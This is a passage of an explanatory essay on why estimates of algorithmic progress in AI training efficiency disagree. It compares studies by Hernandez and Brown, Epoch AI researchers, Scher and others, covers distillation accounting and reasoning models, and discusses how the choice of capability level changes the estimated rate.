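# Why estimates of algorithmic progress in AI differ, and how to judge them

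## What is being estimated, and how far the published figures disagree

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given capability. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a neural network's internal numbers (its parameters) to fit a large body of text, images or other data. Developers can get a better network by using more computation, or by using the same amount more effectively, with a different network design, a different way of adjusting the parameters, or cleaner data. Algorithmic progress refers to the second route, and researchers usually state it as a yearly rate. Forecasters need the rate to estimate when much more capable systems will become affordable. Governments need it because, if a legal threshold is set at a fixed amount of computation, the models that fall below it become more capable every year.

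Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well. Published estimates range from almost no improvement to improvement by a factor of hundreds per year, and some individual studies report intervals nearly that wide.

### The terms, with a small example

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For a language model, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

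Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 means a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of guessing among seven equally likely tokens.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that ties loss to the size of the model and its training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from one that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

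L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model of any size could remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. The exponents α and β are well below 1, so each further cut in loss takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Researchers therefore express the gain from a better method as a multiplier on compute rather than as a reduction in loss.

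Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. A year later the laboratory has a better recipe, and a model with 5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens reaches the same loss with 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter of the compute. The annual factor is 4x. The compute-equivalent gain of the new recipe over the old one is also 4, because the old recipe needs four times the compute to match the new one. If the laboratory now uses the full 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP with the new recipe, its effective compute, measured against the first year's recipe, is 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

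Effective compute is a counterfactual measure. The model should be as good as one trained by the old recipe with four times the budget, but nobody has made that run. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, define effective compute through an imagined run in which someone scales up a 2012 model with more compute, parameters and data and a little tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain more strictly, as a function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the example, f is 4 at 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Most estimates rely on the assumption that f is also 4 at a thousand times that budget, which is not guaranteed.

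The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because most estimates can't separate better algorithms from better data and better training techniques. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts all three together on its topic page *AI software progress*. These estimates exclude faster and cheaper chips. People often confuse them with the falling price of using AI, which is a different measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites price declines of 9x to 900x per year for a fixed capability, but those figures include the effects of hardware, changes in what companies charge, and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run.

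Some authors give a doubling time instead of an annual factor. If efficiency doubles every T months, the annual factor is 2^(12/T). A doubling time of 16 months is 1.7x per year, 8 months is 2.8x, and 3.6 months is 10x. When doubling times are short, an interval that looks moderate in months can be very wide as an annual factor. Going from 14 months to 12 raises the factor from 1.8x to 2x, while going from 4 months to 2 raises it from 8x to 64x.

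### Three ways to make an estimate

A fixed-level comparison starts with a capability level, such as a score on a test. The researcher finds the first model that reached the level, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and draws a line through these models on a logarithmic scale. The slope gives the annual factor. Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that by 2019 newer designs needed 44x less compute to match it. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did the same for recent language models at a series of levels. The method needs very few assumptions, but each line may be based on only a handful of models, so the estimate can be far off. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of GPT-5, which came out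 about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around 5x less training compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a factor of 5^12 per year, or about 240 million.

The statistical model approach fits one equation to many models. In its simplest version, which Ho and colleagues use in the 2025 paper, capability equals k × log(training compute) + b. Here k measures how much capability rises with a given proportional increase in compute, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With their values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, this factor is about 6.

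Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a more elaborate equation to image classifiers, and the 2024 language-model study applied the same approach to text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply a related equation to the "time horizon" defined by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. All these equations can draw on data from many more models than a single line can. They also rely on assumptions about how capability, compute and time are related, and the estimates will be wrong if those assumptions are.

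In controlled experiments, researchers train models themselves using old and new methods, under the same conditions, and measure how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss. This is the only one of the three approaches that changes the method while holding the rest fixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared modern language models with versions lacking the improvements made since 2017, and with an LSTM, a type of network that was standard before the Transformer replaced it. Because such experiments are expensive, the largest models they trained had only around 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models, so their figure for large-scale training is an extrapolation.

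### The published estimates

The table converts doubling times and growth rates into annual factors. The first two rows are historical estimates for image classifiers, so they aren't suitable as current rates for language models.

| Study | Period | Data | Method | Central value per year | Interval per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (history) | 2012–2019 | Image classifiers retrained to AlexNet's accuracy | Fixed-level comparison | 1.7x | None given |
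| Erdil and Besiroglu (history) | From 2012 | Published image classifiers | Statistical model | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | About 231 language models, by loss on standard texts | Statistical model | 2.7x, usually rounded to 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Language models, by an average of ten benchmarks | Fixed-level comparison | 16x (median) or about 60x (weighted mean); own view 20x | 2x to 200x (80%, personal judgement) |
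| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Up to 2025 | Language models, by a scale built from 38 benchmarks | Statistical model | 6x | 1x to 50x (across three model families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | AI agents, by METR time horizon | Statistical model | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Small language models, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | Controlled experiments | 2.1x | None given as a yearly rate |

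Because annual gains compound, five years of progress at 3x per year would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 240, while five years at 10x per year would cut it by a factor of 100,000.

The right-hand column mixes several kinds of uncertainty. A 95% interval from a fitted equation shows how much the estimate might change with a different sample of models, assuming the equation is right. Scher's 80% range is a personal judgement based on the slopes and other studies. The 1x to 50x range in the 2025 paper comes mostly from uncertainty in k, because the only data available for estimating it came from three generations of Meta's Llama models.

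Even a single study's interval can change a lot between versions. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* keeps the preprint's doubling time of about 8 months but gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That is 1.5x to 64x per year, compared with an upper end of 6.3x in the preprint. Ho attributes the wider range to updated data.

The 2025 paper is the most instructive row, because its authors also tried other methods on much the same data. A plain least-squares regression gave 20x per year, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x. Fixed-level comparisons gave a median of 10x and single values from 2x to 400x. When the authors estimated k from all models together instead of within families, they got 2.7x or 3.5x, depending on which models they treated as the frontier, and the interval around the 3.5x was 2.6x to 4.8x. That interval and the one from the regression do not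 overlap. So a good part of the disagreement has nothing to do with who collected which models, and a stated interval leaves out whatever uncertainty comes from the choice of method. (The authors themselves expect the all-models version to come out too low, since it credits compute with some of the work of better algorithms.)

There may be no single true rate, because the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues varies with the compute budget. Their figure of 2.1x per year applies to 2023 compute budgets. At small budgets, they can account for less than 100x in total over the same eleven years, or at most about 1.5x per year.

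### Ho's review and his own range

Anson Ho, a co-author of the two "Ho and colleagues" studies, surveyed this literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI. The intervals for the estimates he charted ranged from about 1.1x to 300x per year. His own guess is 10x per year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, though he suggests it could easily change. His guess covers all training compute, including post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner through methods such as reinforcement learning. Published estimates only partly capture post-training because companies disclose little about it.

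Ho calls the evidence shoddy but still defends "several times per year". Studies using different approaches all allow rates that fast, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. The rate also fits the older results for image classifiers and the figures from AI companies. He also compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, gpt-oss-20b (2025) does much better than GPT-3 (2020). He estimates a gain of 2x to 5x per year, based on how the scores of earlier GPT models rose with compute.

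The agreement between studies is probably somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. The 2025 paper, Scher, and Whitfill and colleagues all take training compute figures from Epoch AI's data, so an error there would push all three the same way. Agreement can also be partly accidental when the figures don't measure the same quantity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known figures with doubling times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. One comes from a study of language-model training, one is a guess by the head of Anthropic, and one comes from the falling price of running models.

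The GPT-3 case is harder to dismiss, but it supports the lower part of Ho's range better than 10x. Ho himself finds 10x awkward over long periods, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and 10x per year implies a million-fold gain between two models whose designs look fairly similar. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of it, but he is not sure that the numbers add up. "Several times per year" therefore seems a fair reading of the evidence, and 10x seems to be an informed guess that goes beyond it.

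Policy documents tend to report less of this uncertainty. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3x to 60x per year. The 3x is the central estimate from the 2024 study and the 60x is Scher's, and the intervals around them extend well beyond that range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its figure from a single 2024 study.

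The spread has nine main causes, listed here in the order in which someone making an estimate would meet them:

1. Researchers measure different things. Some ask how fast it gets cheaper to repeat an existing capability, others how much better methods push the best models forward.
2. The answer depends on the capability level at which they compare compute.
3. Some improvements save more at large budgets than at small ones.
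4. The historical record is thin and selective. It contains the models that someone published, scored on the few benchmarks that stayed useful for years.
5. Developers tuned many older methods poorly, so part of the measured gain may come from better tuning.
6. Laboratories with better methods also tend to choose different amounts of compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate.
7. Training compute figures for past models contain errors, and a method that looks for the cheapest model at each level tends to pick them up.
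8. Companies keep the training compute of most leading models secret.
9. Different equations fitted to similar data give different rates, and the usual intervals ignore that choice.

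## Deciding what to measure: cheaper training or new capabilities

People use the name "algorithmic progress" for at least four quantities, which can move at very different speeds:

- Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to repeat a capability that some model already has.
- Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability a developer can reach with a fixed training budget.
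- Running cost is the price of having a finished model do a given task.
- New abilities are things that no training budget would have bought with the older methods.

A forecaster needs the rate of catch-up progress to estimate when a small group could train a model as capable as today's best. That rate may be badly misleading about how far AI could improve with no extra chips, which depends on the rate of frontier progress.

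### Why catch-up and frontier progress come apart

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of a better method on the curve of performance against investment. The curve shifts left, so more developers can afford a given performance (the "access effect"), and it shifts up, so each developer gets more performance for the same money (the "performance effect"). In the paper's example, the biggest spender reaches a capability first and a developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, but the same improvements keep raising what the biggest spender can do.

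If the curve is simple enough, either shift can be calculated from the other. The equation from the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, capability = k × log(training compute) + b, gave an annual catch-up factor of about 6x. With the same yearly rise in capability, and so the same frontier progress, the factor would be 34x if k were half as large and 2.4x if k were twice as large. So when extra compute adds little capability, it takes a huge amount of compute to match a modest improvement in methods, and catch-up progress looks very fast.

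Scher also gives reasons outside the equation. Followers can use an existing model to generate training data, they know the goal is reachable, and they may learn how the leader did it. None of this helps the leader go further. The reverse can happen when a method works only on large models. Ho's Epoch AI essay suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but probably matters a great deal at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. That would be frontier progress with little or no catch-up progress at GPT-2's level.

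### Running cost

A newer model can take less compute to train but cost more to use. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperforms Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it costs more to use, because the price per token is similar and it generates many more tokens per answer.

For the same reason, price per token is a poor measure of running cost. By Scher's weighting, the price per token at a fixed benchmark score fell about 82x per year. A price study by Gundlach and others, which accounted for the number of tokens used, found a drop of 5x to 10x per year.

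Developers sometimes choose to make training less efficient so that the finished model is cheaper to run. They train a small model on far more text than would give the best score for their training budget. A researcher who looks only at training compute would record this as a loss of efficiency.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation means training a model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). In ordinary training, a language model learns from the one token that came next in the text. In the standard form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives every possible next token, which give it much more information to learn from.

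This can make catch-up far cheaper, but someone has to train the teacher first. Ho notes in the Epoch AI essay that this partly breaks the idea of effective compute. If a laboratory has never trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets it reach its existing capabilities with less compute, but it doesn't give the laboratory higher capabilities for the same 10^25 FLOP. (The line isn't perfectly clean. Students do sometimes outperform their teachers, and Ho thinks OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5.)

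The usual example is DistilBERT, a small version of Google's 2018 language model BERT. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports that the smaller model has 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, and scores 77.0 on GLUE, a set of language tests, which is 97% of BERT's 79.5. Ho's essay quotes an earlier Epoch AI article's estimate that DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, and Ho interprets this as a thirty- to fortyfold reduction.

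The 3% looks like a mistake, because it compares DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a later and much more heavily trained relative of BERT, instead of with BERT, its actual teacher. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT for about 90 hours on 8 graphics processors, or 720 processor-hours. That is 2.9% of the 24,576 processor-hours they give for RoBERTa, which trained for a day on 1,024 processors. They don't report the processor time for BERT, but the saving relative to BERT was probably much smaller.

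Even if the 3% were correct, it would not be a fair compute-equivalent gain. The student falls short of the teacher's score, and the last few points can take the most compute. The student also started with copies of half the teacher's layers. When Sanh and colleagues started from random values instead, the score dropped by 3.7 points, more than the gap between student and teacher. So DistilBERT's 720 hours leave out the part of BERT's training that it inherited through those layers.

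*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) sets out four ways to count the compute, depending on whether one includes training the teacher and running it to produce the student's targets. To see how much counting the teacher matters, suppose the teacher is the 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained on 200 billion tokens with 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The student has 1 billion parameters, learns from 100 billion tokens and, on a generous assumption, ends up as capable as the teacher.

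| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Apparent gain over the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student only | 6 × 10^20 | 20x |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 2.6 × 10^21 | 4.6x |
| Training both models, with the teacher's outputs stored for reuse | 1.26 × 10^22 | 0.95x |
| Training both models and running the teacher | 1.46 × 10^22 | 0.82x |

If the two models came out a year apart, a researcher who counted only the student's training compute would report progress of 20x per year. A full count includes the compute used to train the teacher, so the student's total is higher than the teacher's.

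Experiments by Busbridge and colleagues support the pessimistic rows. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law to the results. When they included the compute for training the teacher, the best distilled student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained normally with the same total compute. Distillation was more efficient only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and then only up to a certain amount of compute, which grew with the size of the student.

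Bui, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation vs. Pretraining from Scratch under a Fixed (Computation) Budget*, gave distillation and ordinary training the same amount of time, which included running the teacher but not training it. Ordinary training processed 4.6 billion tokens in that time, and distillation only 2.6 billion. Plain distillation did no better than ordinary training on GLUE (76.9 against 77.3 for the smaller models), although more elaborate versions scored 1.2 and 1.5 points higher than ordinary training. So distillation can bring gains when the teacher's training isn't counted, but in this test they were modest.

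Leaving out the teacher biases a yearly rate mainly because teachers improve over time. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued that distillation should give a single jump in efficiency, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied, correctly I think, that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size, so each new generation of teachers lets a smaller student reach an old benchmark score.

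If labs put more compute into teacher models and change nothing else, the student models still improve. Anyone who counts only the students' compute will mistake the effect of that extra compute for algorithmic progress.

Whether to count the teacher model's compute depends on the question. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting it, as do draft guidelines from the European Commission. This makes sense for regulators, since a developer could otherwise stay under a compute threshold by distilling. Scher takes the opposite view for catch-up progress and considers it unprincipled to exclude distilled models, because followers will have existing models to learn from. That is reasonable for followers who can download a strong model or pay for access to one, but not for the leader, or if companies restrict access to their models.

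### Abilities that older models lacked

Reasoning models are trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to express this advance as a compute saving. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute. They then used the curve to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match the score of a reasoning model such as o1. Dividing that estimate by the compute of GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model that o1 probably came from, gives the compute-equivalent gain.

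The result for o1 was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across GPQA Diamond and two sets of competition mathematics problems, including MATH, the central estimate was around 10x, and individual values ranged from 1x to 100x. The reasoning training probably increased training compute by less than 20%.

Some of that 10x isn't a training gain, because reasoning models also use more computation per answer. Ho and Berg could separate the two effects because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning. With it, the model produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens. They found that training and longer answers contributed about equally, which would mean roughly 3x each for a total of 10x. This split depends on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training.

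A deeper difficulty is that the older method may be unable to match the new one with any amount of compute. Suppose an older family of models scores 50% on a test and is projected to score 73%, 88% and 95% after successive tenfold increases in compute. A new model that scores 88% with the original compute then represents a 100x gain, and one that scores 95% represents a 1,000x gain, so seven points near the top of the scale change the estimate tenfold. If the older family would in fact have levelled off at 80%, no amount of compute would match either score, and the gain has no finite value. Nobody can check, because nobody trained those larger models. Ho and Berg acknowledge that for very large gains the implied training run may be "purely fictional", since there isn't enough text to support it.

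The gain also differs by task. About 10% of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, showed little. Gains on different tasks don't multiply. If one method gives a 10x gain in mathematics and another gives a 10x gain in writing, the result isn't a 100x gain in any single capability.

### Byrnes's critique of three similar figures

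Byrnes argues that the three well-known doubling times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months agree only by coincidence, because they measure different things. The 8-month figure comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who measured how well models predict text. Byrnes thinks much of that trend reflects growing budgets, because the Transformer's advantage over older networks increases with scale. The 6-month figure comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed that improvements to models and more efficient use of hardware together yield about 4x per year. The 7.5-month figure comes from the price study by Gundlach and others, after they adjusted for cheaper hardware. Byrnes attributes most of the remaining fall in price to distillation.

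He suspects that Amodei's estimate includes some double counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work at 60% of their maximum speed. When the company buys more chips, coordinating them becomes harder, and the rate drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company calls this recovery a 1.5x algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips at full value, it counts the same improvement twice.

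Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than 10x, not counting the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data. The guess is rough, and he says he is no expert. One commenter listed 15 newer techniques that were not tested in the experiments Byrnes relies on. Others objected that Amodei was talking about the current rate, so it is unfair to him to extend 4x a year back over seven years, for a total of 16,000x.

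In another of Byrnes's examples, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. The recent open-source project nanochat can train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost is about 600x lower, having halved every 9 months on average. Byrnes tentatively splits the 600x into 6x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from using the hardware better, 5x from better learning methods and 8x from better data. On his split, the annual factor for the same pair of models is 2.5x for dollars, 1.7x for training compute and about 1.3x for learning methods alone.

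Ho's Epoch AI essay came out shortly after Byrnes's post and addresses the same question, though it doesn't mention him. Ho accepts that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading about where the gains came from. He still defends a rate of several times per year, because he defines progress as needing less compute for the same capability, whether the reason is better algorithms or better data. Under that definition, the overall rate could be high even if Byrnes is right about learning methods.

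Ho also cites two findings that Byrnes's account doesn't easily explain. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Capabilities also improved over the year before Ho's essay without much growth in training compute, so more compute can't fully explain the improvement. Byrnes seems right that the three figures don't confirm one another, but this does not show that the overall rate is low.

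### Whether better data counts

Leaving out data would clearly change estimates of algorithmic progress a lot. In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data helped as much as 12x the compute, and the newest recipe as much as 3.7x. Multiplying these gives 44x, but the reported joint gain of 1.57x per year compounds to only about 15x over six years, so the two gains seem to overlap. The experiment used very little compute, and the researchers suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare. For catch-up progress it makes sense to include data, since a follower benefits from a better public text collection just as much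 as from a better network design. For a forecast of what more researchers or automated research could achieve, it is better to count data separately, because some data improvements come from paying experts to write new material rather than from new ideas. The choice of test can also determine, without anyone noticing, whether an estimate includes data improvements, because better training data helps a lot on benchmarks but much less on predicting a fixed set of ordinary texts.

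### What to state alongside a rate

Anyone who publishes an annual factor should therefore say which of the four quantities it describes, and give the test, the capability level, the years and the range of training budgets. They should also say whether they counted only the compute used to train the final model or also the compute used for teacher models, synthetic data and post-training, whether the factor includes gains from better data, and whether newer models could use more compute per answer.

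The familiar "3x per year" then means roughly that, between 2012 and 2023, the pre-training compute a language model needed to predict standard texts equally well fell by about 3x per year, counting only the model's own training. Scher's median of 16x means that, between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to match a given average score on ten benchmarks fell by about 16x per year. This second figure counts mostly pre-training compute and includes distilled models, as well as reasoning models that were allowed to think for as long as they could. The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, and it would be a mistake to average them.

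## Choosing the capability level at which compute is compared

Two researchers who agree on what to measure can still get very different rates of progress if they compare compute at different capability levels, because each level has its own rate. Sometimes choosing a slightly harder level changes the estimate from 5x per year to a factor of thousands per year.

### How the comparison works

A researcher fits a line through the models that reach a given capability level with successively less compute. If the line falls by 0.5 per year on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, each year. Anson Ho calls these estimates "lines on a graph" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so in practice a "level" is either a narrow band of scores or everything above a minimum.

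Hernandez and Brown compared compute at AlexNet's level of accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained newer designs, mostly from public code, and counted the compute each one used before it first matched that figure. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3x less compute than AlexNet, MobileNet 11x less, two versions of ShuffleNet 21x and 25x less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, 44x less. The trend they reported, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, is based on only these six models.

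The exact level matters even here. AlexNet trained for 90 passes over the training images, but it had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the total gain would have been 30x instead of 44x. Because the gain is spread over seven years, the annual factor would have fallen only from 1.7x to 1.6x.

Hernandez and Brown worried that their rate would depend heavily on the accuracy level they chose, so they also measured progress at the level of ResNet-50, a stronger classifier (92.9% on the same measure). They found a 10x gain in four years, or a doubling every 17 months, and were surprised that this was so close to their first result. But this check compared only two models.

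Another of their classifiers, VGG-11, shows how much a small change of level can affect the comparison. It reached a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed more compute at every accuracy that AlexNet could reach. At AlexNet's level, VGG-11 looks like a loss of efficiency. Slightly above that level, which AlexNet can't reach, VGG-11 might be the first model on the line.

### Why harder levels can give faster rates

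Erdil and Besiroglu criticised the method for this sensitivity and calculated how long the required compute took to halve at five levels of ImageNet accuracy. They scored only each model's single best guess, a stricter measure on which AlexNet scores about 63%. The right-hand column converts their halving times into annual factors.

| Accuracy | Halving time (months) | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
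| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9x |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0x |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000x |

Part of the pattern would appear even with perfect data, because savings look enormous near an older method's ceiling, as they did with reasoning models. Suppose the old method's error rate is 10% plus a term that shrinks with the fourth root of compute, and the new method's is 8% plus the same term. The new method then cuts the compute needed by 1.3x at 60% accuracy, 2.1x at 80% and 16x at 88%. At 90% the saving is infinite, because the old method can't reach that accuracy with any amount of compute. Gains that grow with compute also make savings larger at harder levels, since those levels take more compute to reach.

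The jump in the last row probably has more to do with sparse data. The best models trained without extra images scored around 87% at the time, so very few can have reached 88%, and those few must have come out close together. The first model to reach a hard level is also likely to be expensive, because its developer was spending to set a record. If the next developer reaches the same score on a more ordinary budget, the line starts too high and falls too steeply. Erdil and Besiroglu don't list the models or dates behind each row, so it's hard to tell how much each effect contributes.

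They also argue that Hernandez and Brown found slower progress, with a halving time of 16 months rather than nine, partly because AlexNet's level is low. Their own table doesn't really support this. Near AlexNet's level it gives a halving time of under eight months, about half of Hernandez and Brown's, and the choice of level hardly matters between 60% and 80% accuracy. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as the choice of models or how the two teams counted compute.

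### The same test on language models

In an appendix to their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues made a small comparison at fixed capability levels. They took three well-known language models and looked for later ones that predicted text about equally well with less compute.

| Reference model | Range of loss | Halving time (months) | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87–3.06 | 14.9 | 1.7x |
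| GPT-2 | 2.79–2.93 | 5.9 | 4.1x |
| Gopher | 1.87–2.32 | 6.9 | 3.3x |

Gopher's level is by far the hardest of the three, but it doesn't give the fastest rate. Megatron-LM and GPT-2 have overlapping ranges of loss, yet their halving times differ by a factor of 2.5. The difficulty of the level can't explain much of that, so the likelier cause is which few models happened to fall into each range. Ho and colleagues decided not to rely on the method, both because the result depends on the reference model and because few later models have known training compute. (The appendix also states the result as 5-fold to 100-fold less compute "per year". That must be a slip, because halving times of 6 to 15 months take about three years to add up to such savings.)

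In 2025, Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise on their combined capability scale, on which the best models improve by about 0.55 units per year. They used overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave an estimate of 300x per year, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10x. The two hardest bands gave only 2x each, the opposite of the pattern in image classification. When they instead fixed the compute budget and measured how fast capability rose, the results also varied widely, from 0.1 to 1.6 units per year.

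So harder levels don't always give faster rates. The language-model results all vary erratically, as one would expect from lines fitted to only a few points.

### Scher's study of models from 2023 to 2025

Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applies the method most fully. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database, corrected some apparent errors and, for the main result, kept only models whose compute Epoch AI rated "confident" or "likely". Scher measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company. The index averages scores on ten benchmarks. Scher set capability levels five points apart on the index and included at each level every model that scored at or above it.

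| Index level | Models on the line | Months from first to last | Annual factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 29 | 16x | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 70x | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 28 | 11x | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 28 | 8.6x | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 12 | 210x | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 9 | 17x | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 8 | 26x | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 8 | 16x | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 7 | 30,000x | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 2.1x | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 2 | 11x | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 5.7x | 0 |

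Scher chose the weights by judgement. Levels with only two models on the line got no weight, and the lowest levels got less than most because the data contain few weak early models. For example, GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model on the lines for levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models, probably trained with less compute, had already passed some of those levels.

The median of the twelve rates is 16x. Their weighted geometric mean is 57x, which Scher rounds to 60x, and their unweighted geometric mean is 30x. Leaving out level 45 alone lowers the weighted mean to about 25x, because the fitted line at that level drops by roughly 300x in under seven months, equivalent to 30,000x per year.

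As a check, Scher also compared two Qwen models released 7.5 months apart, which used about 8.6 × 10^24 and 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. At 57x per year, a reduction of that size should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend well. This is weak confirmation, since Scher picked the pair partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency when they came out.

Scher based a prediction on the personal estimate of 20x per year rather than on either headline figure. In September 2025, the lowest-compute model in the data to score 65 on the index was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher expected someone to reach 65 a year later with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% range from one tenth to ten times that figure.

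### The dispute over expensive first models

One critic objected that the result depended mainly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people in the field believe that their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make any later model of similar ability look like a huge advance in efficiency. The critic accepted that catching up with such models really is quick, but wanted a separate figure for catching up with the more efficient GPT, Claude and Gemini models, because a combined figure would not be accurate for either group.

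Scher answered by removing models one at a time, redrawing each line and recalculating its slope. Llama 3.1 405B is the first model on only one line, the one for level 25, and it isn't the most influential model there. Without Grok 3, the slope at level 45 is still over 3,000x per year. Removing both models lowers the weighted mean from 57x to 44x and leaves the median at 16x. The critic conceded that the original claim was wrong, but said the drop in the mean was large for what is probably the effect of one model, and preferred the median.

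Scher seems to have won the argument about those two models, but the critic's broader complaint holds up better. The researcher keeps only models that used less compute than every earlier one, so the line can only slope downwards, and random errors in the compute figures can look like progress. Scher's results ranged from 1.15x to far more than a billion times per year, depending on which models were included. The removal test also shows that some lines depend heavily on a single model. At level 10, where the line has only three models, removing one can change the rate from 70x to anywhere between 1.15x and 10,000,000x.

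Scher agreed that nobody should be confident in a particular number from this method, but noted that most of the results were still well above 3x, the rate Scher had previously believed. The critic's own prediction for September 2026 was 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies a rate of about 13x per year, not far from Scher's 20x. However, the critic thought this measure would overstate true catch-up progress.

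### What happens when the gap is short

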